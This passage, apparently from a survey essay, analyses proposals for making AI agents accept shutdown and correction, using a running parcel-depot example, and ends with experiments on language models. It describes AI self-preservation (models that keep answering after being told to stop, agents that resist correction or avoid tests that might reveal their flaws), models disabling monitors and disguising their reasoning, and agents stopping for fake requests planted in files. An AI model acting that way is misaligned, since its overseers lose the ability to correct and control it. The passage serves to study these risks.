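The comparison agent's goal came from a general method of turning a riggable process into an uninfluenceable one, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with the example of an envelope. If designers tell an agent to maximise whatever reward somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, the agent can't influence what was written. If they refer to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own reward. The designers could instead refer to what somebody would have written there in an hour if the agent had never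 been turned on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the message would have been.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a policy counterfactual and apply it to their robot that hands out wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. If the robot maximises its total reward, it gives everybody a wristband, which is worth 99/100 per guest. Judging age by looks is worth only 149/300, because the robot serves half the guests and loses an average of 1/300 to penalties. The robot wouldn't ask for identification even if asking carried no penalty, because it could then serve only the half of the guests who are old enough.

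The designers replace the event "the guest has a wristband" with "the guest would have a wristband if the robot always asked for identification". Everyone old enough would have one, so the robot now gets 1 for serving an adult and loses 1 for serving a minor. It gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. The robot would do poorly if it followed this default policy, with an average total of −1 per guest, but it only has to work out what would have happened under it.

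The robot also gains a reason to learn the guests' ages. If a guest looks old enough, serving them without asking is worth 1/3 on balance, and knowing their age first would raise that to 2/3. The robot doesn't ask, because the penalty for asking is 1, but it would if the penalty were less than 1/3.

In the depot, the equivalent event is "the certain test would be positive if the agent ran it every morning", which is true exactly when the bug is present. But if the designers chose the spot check as the default, the agent's goal would depend on whether the spot check would have reported the bug, including on days when it would have been wrong.

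The drawback is that people lose control of the switch. If operators take away a guest's wristband for a reason the robot doesn't know, the robot still serves that guest if it believes they are old enough. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore offer a second method, the causal counterfactual, for when people want to use the real event X to direct the agent.

This method uses two unriggable events, Y₁ and Y₀. Y₁ can have positive probability only if X might still happen whatever the agent does, and is never more probable than X under any policy. Y₀ has the same relation to X not happening. The reward is

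$$R=I_{Y_1}R_1+I_{Y_0}R_0$$

where I is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. At least one of the events must remain possible, and each must be statistically independent of the reward attached to it. Once X has become certain, Y₀ is impossible and the agent maximises R₁. Once X has become impossible, it maximises R₀.

At the concert, the two events are "a human checked this guest and found valid identification" and "a human checked this guest and found none". Humans check 1% of guests at random, and the robot can't influence which. A drink counts for or against the robot only if one of these events occurred. The robot therefore has nothing to gain from later sales when it hands out wristbands. At the bar it serves whoever is wearing one, so the humans' corrections control what it does.

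However, the robot now has little reason to learn guests' ages. In the 1% of cases that count, the human has already corrected any mistake, so knowing a guest's age earlier wouldn't improve the robot's choice of whom to serve. It would ask for identification only to avoid the penalty for mistakes at the door, and only if asking reduced its utility by less than 1/300. Compensation has the same limitation when the trigger is a belief. The policy counterfactual makes the robot willing to give up some utility to learn the truth about something its designers defined in advance, while the causal counterfactual lets people correct the robot later but gives it almost no reason to help them.

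Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. They suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to change.

### Checking a plan against goals it did not optimise

Gillen tries to define the fact "*g* is correctly specified" so that it covers flaws the designers haven't listed. The scheme is meant to address Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once somebody optimises for it. A powerful planner with a slightly wrong goal tends to find an extreme plan that satisfies the goal as written but defeats its purpose.

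Machine learning has a similar problem, overfitting, where a model fits its training data in a strange way that fails on other data. Researchers detect it by testing the trained model on data they held back, called the validation set. Gillen suggests describing a goal in more ways than necessary, then holding some descriptions back. The planner optimises the descriptions it receives (the target goal), and designers check the resulting plan against the rest (the validation goal).

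For "bring me some coffee", the target goal might be that the user has hot coffee on the desk in five minutes. The validation goal might include normal use of water and electricity, no loud noises, no change in the number of people in the house, and no unusual spending. A plan that meets the validation goal without being optimised to meet it is probably not exploiting a loophole. In the depot, the target goal would be logged parcels, and the validation goal might cover the weight the vans carry out and the number of customers who report a missing parcel. Double counting would produce a full log and half-empty vans.

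Designers could spoil the check by rewriting the target goal until some plan passes, which amounts to training on the validation set. A planner that knows about the check would also treat it as one more obstacle to get around. Gillen therefore builds the check into the agent's goal. The design uses six components:

- *g* is the target goal and *q* is the validation goal.
- WM is a world model that takes a plan and a goal and works out whether the plan achieves the goal.
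- O is a planner that takes the world model and a goal and produces a plan.
- *h* is a variable inside the world model that stands for "*g* is correctly specified".
- *u* is the goal the agent actually has, which is "*g* if *h*, otherwise shut down".

The agent plans for *u*, and since the right action depends on *h*, it first finds out whether *h* is true. The evidence is whether the planner, if run right now with only *g* as its goal, would produce a plan that also satisfies *q*. The agent therefore runs the planner on *g* alone and checks the plan against *q*. If the plan passes, the agent pursues *g*, and otherwise it shuts down. The agent runs the check itself because Gillen hopes to extend the scheme to agents that discover a validation failure halfway through a task.

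The agent must treat *h* as a logical fact or a fact about the past, since otherwise it would have a reason to make *h* true. Gillen wants the unrigged check to be the only source of evidence about *h*, and admits that specifying such a belief in an advanced agent's world model could be very hard.

The planner inside the check also mustn't know that it is being checked. Otherwise it would produce a plan designed to pass, since passing would improve its chances of achieving *g*. During the check, the world model must therefore predict that the agent will carry out the plan at once. Gillen calls this a "load bearing assumption" and considers it reasonable, because agents routinely simulate others who know less than they do, as when a chess program predicts its opponent's moves. This comparison slightly understates the difficulty, because a chess program doesn't have to hide anything from its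 simulated opponent, whereas one leaked detail, such as a file that describes the validation goal, would defeat the check.

Gillen also gives shutdown a higher utility than success, in case *h* turns out to be manipulable after all. An agent that rigs the check would then rig it to fail, and shut down. In the depot example, suppose shutdown is worth 200 if the bug is there. The table compares this with a belief trigger whose U_S makes shutdown worth 200 whenever the trigger fires.

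| What the agent runs | Fact-conditional, shutdown worth 20 | Fact-conditional, shutdown worth 200 | Belief trigger, shutdown worth 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 90 | 105 |
| Cautious check | 90.2 | 92 | 105.5 |
| Certain test | 92 | 110 | 110 |
| Spot check | 90 | 99 | 118.5 |
| Check that fires most often | 90 | 100 | 120 |

The agent sought out false alarms under the belief trigger, but with a fact-conditional goal a needless shutdown is worth nothing, so it prefers the certain test. The higher payoff also lowers the credence at which it shuts down from 83% to 33%. But an agent that could plant the bug would do so and collect 200. The safeguard makes manipulation end in shutdown, which is better than a flawed agent running all day, but the agent may do damage before it shuts down.

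### Whether the agent needs incomplete preferences

Thornley objected in the comments on the post that the agent would have to believe, falsely, that it can't influence whether its plan passes, and that this belief would conflict with the rest of what it knows. Gillen replied that the agent's beliefs are all true. It knows it could tamper with the check but doesn't want to, just as patients don't falsify their own medical tests, because they need the result to decide what to do next.

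Thornley then asked which outcomes the agent would prefer. To be useful, it must prefer some plan A+ to another plan A when both pass. Suppose its preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If it is indifferent between shutdown and A, it prefers A+ to shutdown and may try to make A+ more likely to pass. If it is indifferent between shutdown and A+, it prefers shutdown to A and may try to make A fail.

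*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* makes a similar argument about any expected-utility maximiser with a shutdown button. If it turns down every chance to spend resources on getting the button pressed or preventing it from being pressed, but spends them on other things, its behaviour reveals incomplete preferences. Thornley recommended training agents to have such preferences, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats them as a requirement.

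Gillen answered that this comparison leaves out *h*. An agent can prefer worlds where its goal is correctly specified and still have no reason to falsify the test, just as patients prefer to be healthy but still want accurate results. Thornley doubted the analogy because patients want true results to serve goals they already have, whereas an agent would want them only if it cared about what people really want. Gillen replied that the designers construct *u* so that the truth about *h* is useful to the agent even if *g* is badly wrong.

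The depot's figures support Gillen on tampering with evidence. The agent's preferences are complete, and it prefers a day without the bug (worth 100) to a shutdown with the bug (worth 20). If it fakes a negative result when the bug is there, it works all day for 0 instead of getting 20 for shutting down. But it would give up as much as 80 in utility to make the bug not exist. Thornley's argument applies whenever the agent can change the fact as well as the evidence. If *h* means "the plan satisfies whatever the validation file contains", editing the file makes *h* true, so the agent has a strong incentive to edit it.

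Steven Byrnes, another researcher who commented on the post, objected that a system that blocks exploits will also block some clever solutions. People want advanced agents to find solutions nobody has thought of, and they call such a solution clever if they like it and an exploit if they don't. Gillen disagreed. He argued that an exploit takes advantage of a difference between the stated goal and the real one, and that a validation goal containing only things people actually want will detect that difference.

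Byrnes then distinguished descriptions that are redundant as far as anyone can tell from those that only record what people expect a solution to look like. Holding back redundant descriptions is good conservative design, but doing the same with expectations rules out surprising solutions. Gillen's coffee example includes both kinds. Nobody wants a loud noise with their coffee, but requiring the agent to use the kitchen kettle would shut it down if it found a better way to heat water. Gillen conceded that the post might have relied too much on such expectations.

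Byrnes also thought the scheme depends on what people do after a shutdown. He cited Richard Feynman's 1986 account of the Space Shuttle's software, which a separate group tested as if it were a customer. Engineers treated any error found at that stage as very serious and studied how it had arisen. If the depot's operators just restart the agent after every failed validation, they will eventually get a plan that passes by luck.

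### When the definition of the flaw is wrong

A fact-conditional goal makes the agent look for a flaw that fits the goal's definition. Suppose the depot's definition covers double counting, but the actual flaw is a label printer that sends parcels to the wrong towns. The agent runs the certain test, finds no double counting, and works all day with complete confidence. A validation goal can cover more flaws than a list, but only those the designers thought to describe.

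Designers might hope to avoid the problem by leaving the agent uncertain about its true goal and letting it learn from people. If people try to shut it down, it could treat this as evidence that it is doing something wrong. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, many agents that receive a shutdown request would then prefer to shut down, because ignoring a justified request could be catastrophic.

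Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* explains why this may not last. Imagine an AI that thinks one of three utility functions is the true one, and that people know which. It starts to pursue U₁, sees its programmers heading for the off switch, and concludes that the truth must be U₂ or U₃. Let *m* be the best compromise it could reach between the two, and *v*₂ and *v*₃ what people would achieve if U₂ or U₃ were true. The AI prefers to shut down if

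$$0.5\,U_2(m)+0.5\,U_3(m)\;<\;0.5\,U_2(v_2)+0.5\,U_3(v_3)$$

Say the compromise is worth 50 either way and people working alone would achieve 70. Between these two options, the AI shuts down, because people know what to aim for even though they are less capable than it is. But it could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which function is true, and then pursue that one. If this is worth 95, the AI resists. An AI that foresees having this option later has a reason to resist from the start.

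People working on historical-fact shutdown, an alternative to utility indifference, were the first to notice the problem. *The Veto Variable* reports that the researchers who proposed the off-switch game had acknowledged a similar one: a robot with other sources of the same information may prefer to disable its off switch, learn, and then decide.

An AI that could never learn the true utility function by observation would have no reason to defer to people. It defers only because it believes that their behaviour reflects that function, and in that case it can learn the function by watching them. Once it expects no more useful evidence, it averages over the remaining possibilities and behaves as if it had a fixed utility function. It will also resist changes to the rule by which it learns, as an ordinary maximiser resists a change of goal.

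If the learning rule leads to the right values, the AI's resistance does no harm and may even be what people would want. Resistance is dangerous when the rule is slightly wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People urge it to shut down, arguing that they would at least get the colour right. Instead, it asks them what their favourite colour is, and once it knows, it no longer needs them.

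The same article records an exchange between Stuart Russell, who advocates this kind of uncertainty, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubts that it makes an AI correctable. Russell replied that the paperclip AI could exist only if its designers had given every other human goal a probability of zero. With a broad prior, an AI would act cautiously and ask permission while it learned. Even if its final estimate were 0.1% off, people might still get 99.9% of what they could have had, far more than they would manage alone. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring once further evidence is no longer worth the effort of gathering, even if it is still uncertain. He expects any learning rule that people currently know how to write to settle far from human values, after which the AI won't let anyone correct the rule.

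According to the article, the main question is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing could correct. Russell is right that a prior broad enough to include the truth would help a great deal. But the reason to have a shutdown mechanism is that designers may have made a mistake they don't know about, and that mistake could be in the prior. *Corrigibility Transformation* adds that the off-switch result assumes an agent that is already trying to maximise a person's utility, and getting an agent to do this is an unsolved problem.

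Yudkowsky also doubts that designers could install a fact-conditional goal. In the article, he says nobody knows how to give an AI a goal such as "maximize staples if snow is purple, else paperclips". Designers train modern systems by rewarding behaviour, and these systems have no place to write down a fact and attach a goal to it. Russell objected that this is true only of deep learning, which future systems may combine with more programmable methods. Gillen's scheme needs such a system, with a separate planner and a world model into which designers can insert *h*.

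In the depot, a single test can make the agent impossible to correct. Before the test, the agent gives the bug a 10% probability, and evidence 45 times as likely with the bug as without it would raise that to 83%, the level at which the agent shuts down. If the agent considers the test infallible, a negative result lowers the probability to zero, and no later evidence can raise it. If the test has a blind spot, the operators can point to half-empty vans and angry customers, but the agent will explain these some other way and keep working. Under Gillen's rule that only the check counts as evidence about *h*, it would disregard them from the start. A belief trigger has the same weakness because it also needs a definition of the flaw, whereas a shutdown button only needs someone to see that something is wrong and press it.

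## Designs that accept correction without a compensation term

Several designs do without a compensation term and instead change which possibilities the agent plans for, which outcomes it compares, what its designers reward, or whose utility it pursues. Most are meant for cases where a person gives the command, so applying them to the depot takes extra assumptions.

### Planning for both instructions

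Causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt credit to Jessica Taylor, makes the agent plan both for an instruction to continue and for an instruction to shut down. The agent ignores any effect its own actions might have on which instruction it gets. It chooses the plan that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid \text{do(continue)}]+\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid \text{do(shut down)}]$$

where "do" means that something outside the agent sets the instruction, whatever the agent did beforehand. An agent with conditional compensation also has no reason to influence the instruction, but it plans as if shutdown will never come. Here shutdown has a fixed weight, so the agent prepares for it. With the depot's brakes connected, the sum is 105 + 20 = 125. Disconnecting them adds one parcel but makes a shutdown worth −1,000, so the sum falls to −894 and the agent leaves the brakes alone.

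Carey and Everitt prove that an agent using causal indifference obeys if the penalty for failing to shut down is large enough, as long as some plan makes obedience possible. Utility indifference needs a stronger assumption, that every plan that is best for U_N when nobody presses the button also leaves the agent able to obey. Causal indifference also avoids dividing by zero, because we can imagine an outsider setting the instruction even when the agent's evidence rules it out, and this removes one difficulty with compensating a belief trigger.

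In the depot, the outsider would set the switch between U_N and U_S. The sum is then 125 whether or not the agent runs the certain test, so the agent has no reason to avoid that test, but it skips any test that loses a parcel. It would keep the software that carries out a shutdown, because that software affects the sum once the switch is set. But the events that normally lead up to the switch don't affect the sum, so the agent would still raise the threshold or discard its diagnostic tools to gain a fraction of a parcel. Carey and Everitt find a similar gap with a human overseer. Their counterexample to utility indifference, an agent that manipulates its operator and then obeys, also scores best under causal indifference.

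Designers could use U_S to fill part of this gap. Suppose U_S adds 50 if the agent leaves a correct statement of whether the log has the bug, and the agent can only run tests before the switch. Without a test, the agent would write "no bug" and be right 90% of the time, for an expected value of 45. With the certain test it would always be right, so it would give up as many as 5 parcels to run it. The spot check would be worth nothing, because the agent could still only guess after an alarm. This rewards investigation without rewarding false alarms. History-based compensation would cancel the incentive, since it subtracts whatever the agent expects from U_S. The designers would still have to define the bug.

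### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* begins by giving the agent the power to refuse a change of goal for free. An agent that can refuse for free has no reason to spend effort on jamming buttons. The designers then reward each action by what the original goal would have gained from it if the agent had refused, whether or not it does refuse, and add a small bonus δ for accepting:

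$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q_G(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbb{1}[i=1]$$

Here *s* is the situation, *a*₀ is an action combined with refusing updates, and *a*₁ is the same action combined with accepting them. Q_G is the total reward the agent could expect under its original goal G. The agent maximises only the reward for its present action, so it has no reason to prefer one later goal over another. It gets the reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so the action cannot tamper with the reward.

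In Hudson's example, an agent can walk straight to a target, past a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, or first detour to a button that disables such requests. Walking straight and refusing shutdown is best under the original goal, so walking straight earns the highest reward, and accepting shutdown on the way adds δ.

Theorem 3.1 covers every goal that places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. The transformed goal is corrigible in the sense that the same actions would still be best if the agent's goal were guaranteed to survive all authorised updates. Until the first request arrives, the agent also performs as well as it would have with the original goal. The proof assumes that an action has the same consequences whichever goal the agent has.

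In an extension that covers successors, the agent can also refuse updates on behalf of any agents it creates. Creating an agent that lacks the same property incurs a penalty larger than anything the original agent could gain. This requires a list of the actions that create agents without the property. Hudson suggests approximating this list, for now, with actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

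The depot agent would expect 105 parcels if it refused to switch goals, with or without the certain test, so running the test and avoiding it both earn 105 + δ. As with history-based compensation, the agent neither avoids the test nor gives up a parcel to run it. It would also disconnect the brakes or delete the shutdown rule if this added a parcel to the log. Hudson acknowledges that the method does not strictly discourage the agent from preventing updates when it loses no reward by doing so, and therefore wants tampering with the update channel to reduce the agent's reward at least slightly.

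Two experiments on small grids compared the transformation with ordinary training. In the first, the agent had to cross two tiles, each of which shut it down 90% of the time unless it had pushed a button to disable that tile. Only one tile was an authorised channel. In the second, the agent earned a reward for every fruit it picked, but picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update that would make it pick only ripe ones. The table gives results for the first experiment with both tiles active and for the second with fruit on 60% of the available squares.

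| Version of the agent | Accepts shutdown | Disables authorised tile | Accepts new goal | Supervised fruit picked per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6% | 11% | 5% | 7.8 |
| Small reward for accepting | 6% | 11% | 5% | 7.9 |
| Large reward for accepting | 9% | 11% | 96% | 1.1 |
| Unable to refuse | 0% | 63% | 30% | 0.3 |
| Transformed goal | 89% | 3% | 98% | 1.1 |

The agent that could not refuse most resembles a depot agent with an uncompensated belief trigger. It learned to avoid the fruit that would change its goal and also picked fewer ripe fruit, much as the depot agent skipped a useful inspection because it might reveal the bug. The transformed agent picked fruit without regard to supervision and accepted the update when it came. When only 20% of squares had fruit, the transformed agent still accepted the new goal in 95% of runs, while the agent with the large reward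 fell to 74%.

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models were told to cheat on coding tasks that they could not pass otherwise, and a monitor would stop them if it detected the cheating. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time with the original goal and 1% of the time with the transformed one. The rate at which they tried to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to almost zero. This is weak evidence for the mathematics, because the prompt with the transformed goal explicitly told the models not to disable the monitor, and they may simply have followed that instruction.

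### Comparing only days of the same length

Thornley's first theorem concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. Let *P* be what the agent expects after a press and *U* what it expects otherwise. If the probability of a press is *p*, the agent faces the gamble

$$pP+(1-p)U$$

If the agent prefers *U* to *P*, it will choose the smallest *p* on offer, and if it prefers *P*, it will choose the largest. According to David Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the proof needs six assumptions. The agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. It prefers a higher chance of something better, and it is indifferent to moving probability between equally good gambles. It plans by working backwards from its later choices, and it doesn't care for its own sake whether it has tried to manipulate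 the button.

This model requires *P* and *U* to stay the same whichever action the agent takes, so a belief trigger doesn't fit it exactly. They change in the depot, where a day without shutdown is worth 105 if the agent never tests, but 100 after a negative result from the certain test. The depot agent still avoids the test, but this follows from the arithmetic of the test rather than from Thornley's theorem.

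He proposes training agents that have no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Such an agent may prefer a full day with 100 parcels to a full day with 90, but has no preference between either one and a day that ends early. Since shutdown shortens the trajectory, the agent should have no reason to sacrifice anything to prevent it.

Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues trained agents towards this in 2026, on grids where the agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. They scored each agent on neutrality, which is highest when it makes every possible length equally likely:

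$$\text{Neutrality}=-\sum_{l}P(l)\log_2 P(l)$$

A second score, usefulness, measures how close the agent comes to the best possible number of coins, given how long the game turns out to be. The agents did nearly as well as possible on both scores.

Thorstad objects that these scores hide a loss. If a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button, an ordinary agent presses it and collects more coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. He compares this to someone who reasons that, whether or not he is jailed for tax evasion, he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes. That person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, and a neutral agent likewise ignores the value of a longer game. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Thorstad thinks that whether to accept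 the loss depends on how serious the shutdown problem is, and that existing arguments haven't established this.

Hudson raises the further problem that the method treats even a very small probability of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were certain. An agent that does its best for every length of time it might run will prepare for a long run even when someone is almost sure to switch it off.

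How the depot agent would treat the test depends on how its designers carry out the proposal. If it tries to perform best on full-length days, it compares 105 parcels without the test with 100 after a negative result, and gives up as many as 5 parcels to avoid testing, as it did under conditional compensation. If its designers train it for neutrality, it has an incentive to test instead. It scores 0 for not testing, 0.47 for the certain test and 0.72 for the check that fires most often, so it would favour the check with the most false alarms. If it could switch itself off, it should do so on half of all days.

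The proposal gives no protection when the trigger corrects the goal instead of ending the day. A day with the corrected goal is as long as a day with the old one, so the agent can prefer the old one. It expects 105 logged parcels if it never finds the bug and 100 if it tests and repairs the log, so it would again give up to 5 parcels to avoid finding the bug.

### When the person and the agent know different things

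An agent might welcome correction because it shares the person's goal and lacks some of her information. The robot in the original off-switch game waits for approval because it and the person receive the same payoff, which is zero if the robot is off, and only she knows whether its plan is good. An agent that shared the depot operators' payoffs would value the certain test at 8 parcels, as they do, and would look for the bug without any bonus.

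*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the agent knows. In its main example, an agent has code to delete a user's files. The user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the agent knows which of the two versions the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

| User's system | Old code | New code |
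|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits for approval, the user can base her decision only on her own version. She approves on 2.0 and refuses on 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair averages 1.75 if the agent runs old code without asking and waits only with new code. The agent therefore bypasses the off switch half the time, even though both players are perfectly rational and want the same thing.

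Trying to fix this by telling the person more can make the agent defer less. In a second example, the user's system may be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code may be type A or type B, again with equal probabilities.

| User's system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of her version, the agent does best by always waiting. She approves on 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average payoff of 1. If she sees the whole number, the agent does best by running type A without asking and waiting only with type B. She can then infer from the waiting that the code is type B, and she refuses only on 1.0. The average payoff is then 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the agent still always waited. Seeing the whole number therefore helps more when she can also infer the code's type from the agent's waiting.

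Garber and colleagues prove that extra information never lowers the payoff if both sides use it optimally. This is the two-player counterpart of Good's theorem, and it means that such an agent has no reason to avoid information. But they find no consistent relation between information and deference. Giving the agent less information can make it wait less, and so can letting it send more messages. In one construction, one more message takes the agent from always waiting to almost never waiting. At the extremes, the agent can always wait if its observations add nothing to the person's, and it never needs to wait if the person's observations add nothing to its own.

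An agent that has tested its own log may be at the second extreme, because it already knows everything its operators know about the bug. It would then decide for itself whether to shut down. That does no harm if the agent shares its operators' payoffs, but an agent with a flaw in U_N does not share them.

People may also draw the wrong conclusion, or none, when an agent waits. Garber and colleagues consider a person who ignores what she could learn from the agent's choice, and show that giving her better information can then lower their shared payoff. The agent might therefore have a reason to keep her less informed, even though they have the same goals.

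### Ranking obedience above the task

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* builds on this game but makes the agent wait whatever the information. To get round his impossibility result for a single reward, he uses five separate ones, ranked by weight:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or for switching itself off.
2. Access to the off switch: a penalty for changing the probability that the switch works.
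3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent tells people is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing how well a range of other goals could be met.
5. The task itself, with a payoff between −*B* and *B*.

The agent maximises the weighted sum, with weights α₁ to α₅. One of the conditions on the weights is

$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5$$

so that no combination of truthfulness, low impact and success at the task can outweigh deference. Theorem 1 says that in a single round the agent waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, and then does the task as well as it can. More information for the person can't reduce its deference, because the reward for waiting doesn't depend on what anyone knows.

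Theorem 3 extends this to many rounds, and to rewards that the agent has learned imperfectly. Successors inherit the same five values. However, the theorem requires every safety margin to exceed

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5)$$

where γ is the discount factor, the value of a reward one round later relative to the same reward now. One of these margins is at most α₄, while the bracket is larger than 4α₄, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. The theorem therefore covers only agents that care very little about later rounds. Its bound on the probability of failure also grows more than ninefold with each extra round, so it soon says nothing unless the errors are tiny.

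Nayebi also acknowledges that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these conditions, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. Auditors can efficiently check a limited number of steps, but an attacker who rewrites the agent may produce one that misbehaves after those steps.

Under this scheme, if a belief trigger makes the agent shut itself down, the shutdown counts as a failure of deference and earns −1, the same as acting without approval. The designers would have to make the agent report the flaw and wait instead. But the agent gets the full +1 for truthfulness as long as it says nothing false, even if it says nothing at all.

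Suppose the depot's operators ask the agent every morning whether it knows of a bug, and switch it off if it says yes. An agent that hasn't tested can truthfully say no. If its task reward is the number of logged parcels, and the first four rewards are the same whether or not it tests, it would again give up to 13 parcels to avoid the test, so that it can keep truthfully saying no.

The reward for keeping the switch working could cause similar trouble. It compares the agent's beliefs about the switch before and after an action. If the later belief includes the result of a test, an agent that is 90% sure the switch works expects a penalty of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 for testing it and none for leaving it alone. The penalty should therefore exclude changes of belief that come only from learning.

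### What a request tells an agent

Thorstad doubts that Thornley's theorem shows much about an agent that has received a request to shut down. He gives the example of a dog with something in its mouth. The dog would rather eat it, but when told to drop it, prefers to drop it. Similarly, an artificial agent might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked.

Thorstad's first reason is that a request is evidence that something is wrong. The second is that an agent that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent between obeying a request and evading it, which violates the last of the six assumptions. Thornley had argued that it would be hard to train an aversion to manipulating the button. Thorstad replies that designers need to train that aversion separately only if the agent is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe after people have urged it to stop.

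Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, so almost nothing constrains it in a new situation. If there are many ways to carry on and only one way to shut down, most of those functions favour carrying on. He answers that current models do generalise. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never encountered one.

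Thorstad limits his case to existential catastrophes, where even an agent that cares only a little about people has a strong reason to listen. It has less reason to listen when it is asked to stop because a log is miscounting. His argument is also weaker for a belief trigger, because nobody makes a request and the agent has to find the evidence itself. How much it wants to find that evidence depends on how much it cares about what the designers meant. An agent that cared enough would look for the bug anyway, but the designers wanted a trigger in case the agent didn't care enough.

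### How language models respond when told to stop

Developers train today's language models towards the behaviour they want, correct major problems before release and patch rarer ones later, as Hudson describes. They don't write a U_N and a U_S into the models. Users then tell the models in words when to stop. Experiments can show how well this works, but not what utility function, if any, would describe the result.

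Schlatter and colleagues (2026), whose results Thorstad summarises, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often the models resisted shutdown. When a prompt told them to comply, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted 2% of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Adding that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task reduced Grok 4's rate only to 67%. Telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced the rate to 2%.

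Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied in 2025 that the remaining resistance came from unclear instructions. According to Thorstad, they eliminated it in three leading models by explaining that the way to shut down was to keep asking for the next problem. Resistance also disappeared when they gave a reason for the shutdown, even though it was that a more capable system would replace the model. This suggests that many of the models were trying to finish the task and had not understood that the shutdown came first. It doesn't show what the models would do if a clear order from their operators conflicted with a goal acquired in training.

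*ShutdownMod*, from October 2026, tests seven newer models on a wider range of work. It inserts a request to stop at various points in recordings of agents and developers working on software, and gives the agent an optional way to check the request's signature. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

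The authors also ran a smaller test without the signature check, and another in which they hid unauthorised requests in files the agent had to read. In that last test, stopping was the mistake. These are the results for the command-line tasks:

| Model | Fails to stop, check available | Fails to stop, no check | Stops for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
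| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When models had no way to verify requests, those that obeyed genuine ones most readily also tended to obey fake ones. Designers of a belief trigger face the same trade-off when they set the threshold, because a lower threshold makes the agent easier to convince of a real flaw but also easier to fool.

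The signature check comes closest to the depot's test. On the command-line tasks, agents called the request suspicious in 39% of the responses that failed to comply. Most of these agents were runs of Qwen, and few had used the check. An agent that doubts a request and carries on without checking it, when it could check without giving anything up, looks a lot like the depot agent avoiding its test. But a second model labelled the reasons based on what the agents wrote, and those reasons may not have caused the behaviour.

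Verification wasn't always enough either. In the sessions with real developers, 61% of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some agents kept working so they could finish first. One received a budget warning that ended with an order to stop, and treated it as a reason to apply its fix quickly. In about three-quarters of the failures without the check, across both sets of tasks, the agent neither refused nor asked for more time and just kept working.

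*ShutdownMod* measures only what a model does after a request arrives. The paper points out that a model would get a perfect score if it persuaded its operator never to send a request. A model that never looked for its own flaws would also get a perfect score. To test a belief trigger, researchers could give a model a standing order to stop if it finds that its instructions are flawed, put the evidence where an optional check would reveal it, and count how often the model runs the check. They would also need a control group without the standing order, since a model might skip the check simply because it is busy with other work.
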